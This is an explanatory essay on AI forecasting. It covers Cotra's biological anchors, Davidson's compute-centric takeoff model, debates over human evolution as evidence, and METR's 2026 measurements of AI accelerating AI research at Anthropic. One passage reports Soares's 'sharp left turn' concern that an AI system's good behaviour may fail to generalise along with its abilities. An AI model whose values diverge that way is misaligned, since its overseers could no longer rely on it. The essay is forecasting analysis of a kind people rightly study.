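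In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after the main run. That is a fifth of Grok 4's total. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took this as a warning that limits on computing power might do little to slow the spread of AI. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement did not cover every model, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more. Even so, frontier models were improving without record amounts of computation, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly.

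Training Grok 4 took 14.3 orders of magnitude less physical computation than the evolution anchor. If training compute grows fivefold a year from 2025, it will close that gap in about 20 years. At 2.5-fold a year, it will take about 36. Better algorithms shorten both times, but nobody knows how long they will keep improving at the recent rate.

### The argument over the retrospective

In February 2026, Alexander put most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. People who gave later dates mostly expected today's methods to fail. He concluded that Cotra had been right about almost everything except two growth rates, and that correcting them would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later. He was less sure about the anchors. Their average turned out plausible, but he couldn't tell whether that was because of good method or luck.

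A commenter replying on the forum LessWrong was much less generous, arguing that Cotra's forecast was wrong, that Yudkowsky's had been better, and that the evolution anchor showed why. More than 90% of that anchor came from nematodes, whose computation had no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. The commenter took this as a sign that the process behind the anchors had lost touch with reality, and thought that averaging several such estimates would hide the problem instead of fixing it.

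Alexander's defence was that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The reply compared this to an economist's GDP forecast in which the low estimate assumes the return of Christ and the high one assumes visiting aliens. The two might cancel, but a prime minister who saw them would have doubts about every estimate in between.

That is a fair reason to look harder at the other anchors, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. Cotra derived the neural network anchors from the size of the brain and measurements of how models learn, without using the evolutionary total. Evolution also contributes so little before 2052 that removing it would have moved her median only a few years earlier, so it can't account for an error of twenty years.

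The reply also disputed Alexander's claim that AI had progressed without any change of paradigm. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer, a technique known as test-time compute. The reply estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. If abilities can rise without a matching rise in training compute, a forecast based on training compute alone will miss some of the progress. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that long answers soon become more expensive than hiring a person, so test-time compute gave AI a large boost but can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

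How much credit the framework deserves also depends on how freely people can adjust it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Another participant in the discussion asked why he didn't admit that his intuition came first, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that, as he remembered it, working with the model had changed his intuitions. Still, his result suggests that the framework is more useful for showing which inputs people disagree about than for settling the date.

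### Which anchors events have tested

Events since 2020 have thoroughly tested the growth rates and begun to test the lowest anchors. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, or about 240-fold in total, Grok 4 was equivalent to a run of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, yet the world economy has not begun to double every two and a half years. Cotra originally gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, and it now deserves less.

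The short-horizon anchor, at 10^31 FLOP, is still about a hundred times higher. Alexander considers it ruled out already, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, without having transformed the economy. But he uses "horizon" to mean the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, while in Cotra's model it means the wait for feedback during training. A system trained on very quick feedback might still learn to do tasks that take days, so the length of the tasks it can do doesn't settle which anchor is right.

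Even after this allowance for better algorithms, the evolution anchor is 12 orders of magnitude above Grok 4. On Cotra's hypothesis, a run of 10^29 FLOP had very little chance of producing transformative AI. That none has done so is therefore almost no evidence against the hypothesis and, if anything, slightly favours the evolution anchor over the lifetime anchor. The rapid improvement of AI systems is evidence in the other direction, but its strength depends on how close those systems are to being transformative.

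If a developer trains a transformative model in the next few years, the evolution anchor will have been a very poor estimate of the compute required, though 10^41 FLOP will still be a correct upper bound. If progress stalls, it will start to matter when anyone could afford that much compute. That date depends mainly on whether computing can become a million times cheaper and whether anyone will spend 1% of a large country's GDP on a single training run, and there is very little evidence so far about either.

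## Drawing conclusions about takeoff from a compute requirement

Takeoff depends on how AI ability changes as compute grows, and the compute needed to train a general intelligence gives only one point on that curve. Ability might rise steadily as training runs approach 10^41 FLOP, or stay low until the last tenfold increase and then rise sharply. The figure also covers only the evolutionary search that produced humans, so we can't use it to estimate how much more compute it would take to go well beyond human ability.

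### Two worlds with the same limit

Imagine two worlds in which 10^41 FLOP is exactly enough to train an AI system that can do every cognitive task people do. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a system trained with 10^23 FLOP, like GPT-3, can do none of them. Let x be the number of orders of magnitude above 10^23. In the first world, the share of tasks AI can do is:

share = x / 18

In the second world, it is:

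share = (x / 18)^20

| Training compute (FLOP) | Share of tasks in the first world | Share of tasks in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0% | 0% |
| 10^32 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 10^38 | 83% | 3% |
| 10^40 | 94% | 32% |
| 10^41 | 100% | 100% |

Knowing only the limit isn't enough to tell the two worlds apart. In the first, AI can do a fifth of the tasks at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 14 orders of magnitude below the limit. In the second, it needs about 4 × 10^39 FLOP to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, going from a fifth of the tasks to all of them would take more than 14 years in the first world and less than a year and a half in the second.

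Neither curve has a jump. The second is steep, but AI still passes through every level on the way up. The limit is also consistent with a true discontinuity, where AI might do nothing useful just below 10^41 FLOP and everything just above it.

The upper bound limits how much more compute developers would need. If 10^41 FLOP is enough with 2020 methods, they need at most 12 more orders of magnitude of effective compute after Grok 4, which would take a little under 12 years at 10.7-fold growth a year. It could take longer if growth slows, or far less time if most of the important abilities require similar amounts of compute.

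### Continuity as a premise

In her 2020 report, Cotra used a view about the shape of progress to judge the biological figures, rather than deriving that view from them. If the lifetime anchor were right, a company could probably have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. AI would have gone from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the economy to adding hundreds of trillions, and world growth would have jumped straight from about 3% to about 30% a year. Cotra counted this against the anchor because technology usually improves more gradually. She accepted that there are exceptions, but thought AI would already have been much more valuable if so little compute were enough.

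She reduced the probability of low compute requirements, leaving almost no chance of a requirement below 10^23 FLOP. The reduction shrank steadily to zero between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, and she made none above that. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution, 10% in the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% in each of the others.

Her reason for the cut was that some company would already have paid for such a profitable model. But companies invest when they expect a profit, which is easier to foresee if slightly smaller models are already nearly as useful. If ability appeared abruptly, a company could stop one order of magnitude short without knowing that a larger model would be profitable. The market argument therefore also depends partly on continuity.

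Someone in 2020 who rejected continuity should have restored some of that probability and perhaps given the lifetime anchor more than 5%, which would have made early dates more likely. The evolution anchor would have barely changed, because nearly all of its distribution lies above 10^27 FLOP. They could still have accepted 10^41 as a soft upper bound, but they couldn't have cited the report as evidence for a gradual takeoff, because gradual progress was one of its assumptions.

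Developers have since trained models with more effective compute than any amount in the range Cotra cut, and none was transformative. That supports the cut whether or not progress is continuous. Progress has also been fairly smooth. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander counts only two kinks in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in the length of tasks models could complete around 2024. This record is better evidence about AI than the fossil record is. It rules out a curve as extreme as the second one above, on which today's systems would be useless, but not one that rises gently through the easier tasks and steeply through the harder ones.

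### Davidson's takeoff model

To estimate takeoff speed, a forecaster needs at least two points on the curve and an estimate of how fast AI developers will move between them. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added both to Cotra's framework in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

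Davidson's takeoff therefore ends at roughly human-level AI, the point at which other writers say takeoff begins. He treated the next stage separately and guessed that AI would go from matching professionals to greatly surpassing them in less than a year.

Tom Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^36 FLOP to train AI that could do every cognitive task and 10^32 to train AI that could do a fifth of them. He called this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap, and considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Developers cross the gap with better algorithms, cheaper computing and bigger budgets.

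Davidson first estimated how long it would take to cross four orders of magnitude of effective compute without help from AI. Effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers could still increase the share of the world's AI chips used in their biggest training run, and by about 0.4 a year after that. At an average of 0.5 a year, the crossing would take eight years.

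He then added the help that AI gives to research. If AI automates a fraction x of the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least:

minimum speed-up = 1 / (1 – x)

If AI can also do far more of its own tasks than people ever did, output rises further, until the tasks that still need people hold everything else up. With Davidson's guess about how severe that bottleneck is, the limit is:

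maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 – x)^3

Automating 20% of research tasks would make research between 1.25 and about 2 times as fast, and automating half of them would make it between 2 and 8 times as fast. Faster research produces better algorithms and chips, which allow AI to automate more tasks and speed up research further.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
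| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median after varying all the inputs | 3 |

Without help from AI, the full model predicts a slower takeoff than the simple one because it includes more bottlenecks. Help from AI shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The median takeoff time falls further when the inputs vary, partly because some combinations are impossible (a low training requirement rules out a large gap) and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

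### How the requirement affects the speed

In Davidson's model, AI that is easier to build also takes off faster, for two reasons. First, the gap can't be larger than the distance between the biggest existing training run and the full requirement. Second, developers would reach the gap while their biggest run still used only a small fraction of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it by using more chips.

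In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave his personal odds for two requirements:

| Length of takeoff | Chance if the median requirement is 10^36 FLOP | Chance if it is about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

He found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years out of the model unless the requirement was at least 10^38 FLOP. The evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, is a thousand times higher. Someone who takes it as an estimate of the requirement should therefore lean towards a slow takeoff, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution. If the anchor is only an upper bound, it doesn't support either conclusion, because the true requirement could be 10^31 or 10^40 FLOP.

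Even a known requirement of 10^41 wouldn't guarantee a slow takeoff. In the second imaginary world, the steep curve has that requirement but a gap of only 1.4 orders of magnitude. Davidson's result reflects his judgement that a large gap is most plausible when full automation is very hard.

The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains that, for a fixed training requirement, a faster takeoff means human-level AI arrives later. If partial automation comes only shortly before full automation, the earlier systems have less time to speed up research.

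Davidson's model also assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. But he argued that smooth progress can still be very fast, and estimated about a 15% chance of takeoff in under a year even without sudden kinks. For his overall odds, he adjusted the model's results by eye to allow for kinks.

Davidson's full report discusses Christiano's proposed measure of abruptness, which is based on how long the world economy takes to double in size. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson turned this into a ratio between one doubling time and the next, and called a ratio of four or more fast. From 1100 to 1913 the ratios were between two and three, and since then they have all been below two. If growth jumped straight from 3% to 30% a year, the doubling time would fall from about 23 years to 2.6, a ratio of nearly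 nine. Davidson thought there was more than a 20% chance of a ratio above eight at some point. He therefore took seriously the kind of jump that Cotra had counted against the lifetime anchor.

### Brain size as an input

Some of Davidson's evidence for the size of the gap came from human brain size. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this ("heroically", he wrote) to a brain ten times larger, which would add about 120 points. He thought that would be enough to take an AI from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. A neural network ten times larger also needs about ten times as much training data, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

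He made a similar argument from chimpanzees, whose brains have about a third as many synapses as human brains. Perhaps a chimpanzee could do less than a fifth of human cognitive tasks, even if its species had evolved to do them. Tripling a model's size might then be enough to take it from a fifth of these tasks to all of them, and would require about ten times as much training compute.

The hominin comparison thus becomes one number in a compute model, and some of the old disputes still apply. Yudkowsky thought better algorithms explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. If so, the gap in effective compute is larger than the gap in brain size, because effective compute includes the quality of algorithms. Christiano had objected that natural selection wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the relevant abilities. Davidson allows for this by imagining chimpanzees that had evolved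 to do human tasks, but nobody knows what such animals could do.

Davidson himself raised a more serious problem, which is that brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, while AI systems are far better at some tasks than at others. Because AI systems can memorise huge amounts of information and never get bored, they might automate 20% of all tasks long before they could automate the rest. He pointed out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that were nowhere near able to automate all of them.

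Evidence from AI suggested a larger gap. GPT-3's training used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might be needed, or about five orders of magnitude in total. Language models also seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others. If a fifth of tasks could be learned from feedback after ten seconds while the rest needed feedback after a month, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude.

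His estimate of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between these and the one or two suggested by evidence from brains. The choice matters a great deal because, by his calculation, developers could cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years without help from AI.

### The sharp left turn

Other writers continued to use human evolution as direct evidence that AI ability will jump. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, predicted a "sharp left turn". He argued that an AI system will at some point generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in most of what it can do. His example was that humans reached the Moon using brains that natural selection had never shaped for rocket engineering.

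Soares was mainly worried that the system's good behaviour wouldn't generalise along with its abilities, just as humans don't devote their lives to spreading their genes. That worry is separate from the claim that the abilities would generalise. Only the claim about abilities matters for the shape of takeoff, and it doesn't depend on how much compute the system took to train.

Pope replied in 2023 that the human leap came from culture, which stopped each generation's learning from going to waste, and that AI training has no such waste to remove. He still thought AI progress could speed up sharply in two ways that don't depend on the comparison with human evolution. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could set out to gather training data that would give them new abilities.

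AI largely avoids this kind of waste in training, because a model keeps what it learns and developers reuse the data and code. But what a model works out during a single task is often lost when the task ends. If developers found a reliable way for every copy of a model to keep and share those lessons, AI might get a one-time gain something like the one humans got from culture. The gain would probably be smaller, because models already start with much of what people have written down.

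Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would work like brains, disputed the underlying comparison between evolution and training. In a 2021 essay and later writing, he compared the genome to the code that researchers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. On this view, evolution corresponds to the researchers' work of developing the code.

If Byrnes is right, the change from apes to humans was a change of code, so it can't show how ability rises during training or with larger training runs. At most, it shows that a modest change of design can have large effects. The 10^41 FLOP would also be a limit on all the computation used to search for a good design, rather than on a single training run. The biological guide to a single run would be the 10^24 FLOP that one brain performs from birth to adulthood.

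Byrnes doesn't expect a gentle takeoff either. In 2025 he argued that researchers might discover a new, brain-like kind of algorithm that needs surprisingly little compute to train, and that AI could then go very quickly from unimpressive to far beyond human ability. Pope and Byrnes both deny that evolution resembles AI training, but they can still disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they need other evidence to settle that.

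### Measuring acceleration directly

Some of that evidence now comes from AI systems themselves. METR tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released since 2024, they have doubled roughly every three and a half months, or grown about tenfold a year.

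Revenue is another measure, but the total can easily mislead. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had accelerated.

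The most detailed study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

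Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A forecaster interested in takeoff needs to know whether progress jumped once or its rate increased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because they continue along a steeper line.

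According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Davidson's model includes this feedback, but a forecast based only on the size of training runs would miss it.

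A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that Cotra's 2020 forecast was too late mainly because it left out AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's model includes this feedback, along with higher spending limits, and gave a median date of 2043, compared with 2053 from Cotra's framework. But algorithms improved much faster between 2020 and 2025 than Cotra assumed, and most of that improvement came before the acceleration that METR measured. The missing feedback therefore explains little of the error so far, though it may matter a great deal from now on.

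### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who had no part in her METR colleagues' assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better algorithms and larger training runs had each contributed one unit of progress a year. If larger training runs still contribute one unit, algorithms must contribute three for the total to double from two to four. Cotra put the required speed-up in algorithmic progress at two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

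Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model in which labour and computation for experiments matter equally:

research progress = √(labour × computation for experiments)

Making progress two to three times faster with the same computation then takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the faster rate. Cotra concluded that Anthropic's researchers might be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up staff had reported informally. She stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

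Davidson's formulas suggest that a tenfold gain in research labour would require AI to have automated somewhere between 54% and 90% of research tasks. Davidson had expected AI to automate only about 20% to 40% of AI research tasks by the time it could automate 20% of tasks in the wider economy. If Cotra's estimate is right, automation may be much further along in AI research than in other work, or AI may be closer to full automation than its economic effects indicate.

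Other evidence on researchers' speed is weaker. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If the code was of similar quality, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' total output. Kwa noted that some colleagues at METR disagreed.

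Controlled experiments have become harder to run. METR (2026) found in February that more and more developers were refusing to join a study that required them to do some of their work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, so the study probably underestimates the benefit.

### What one year of data can show

Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thought that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, and noted that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

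A single year of progress at twice the old rate is consistent with very different futures. If the rate stays there, the next two years will bring four years of progress at the old rate, but if it doubles again each year, they will bring twelve. Which happens depends on whether help from AI grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, and measurements over the next year could begin to distinguish the two cases.

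We can't answer that question by studying human evolution, because natural selection didn't get better at designing brains as the brains improved. The fossil record also shows only the outcome of one search, while METR can compare the same company before and after its researchers began to rely heavily on AI. But METR's measurements mostly cover well-specified tasks that current models can already attempt, so METR might not detect a sudden change in harder, more open-ended work until it had begun.
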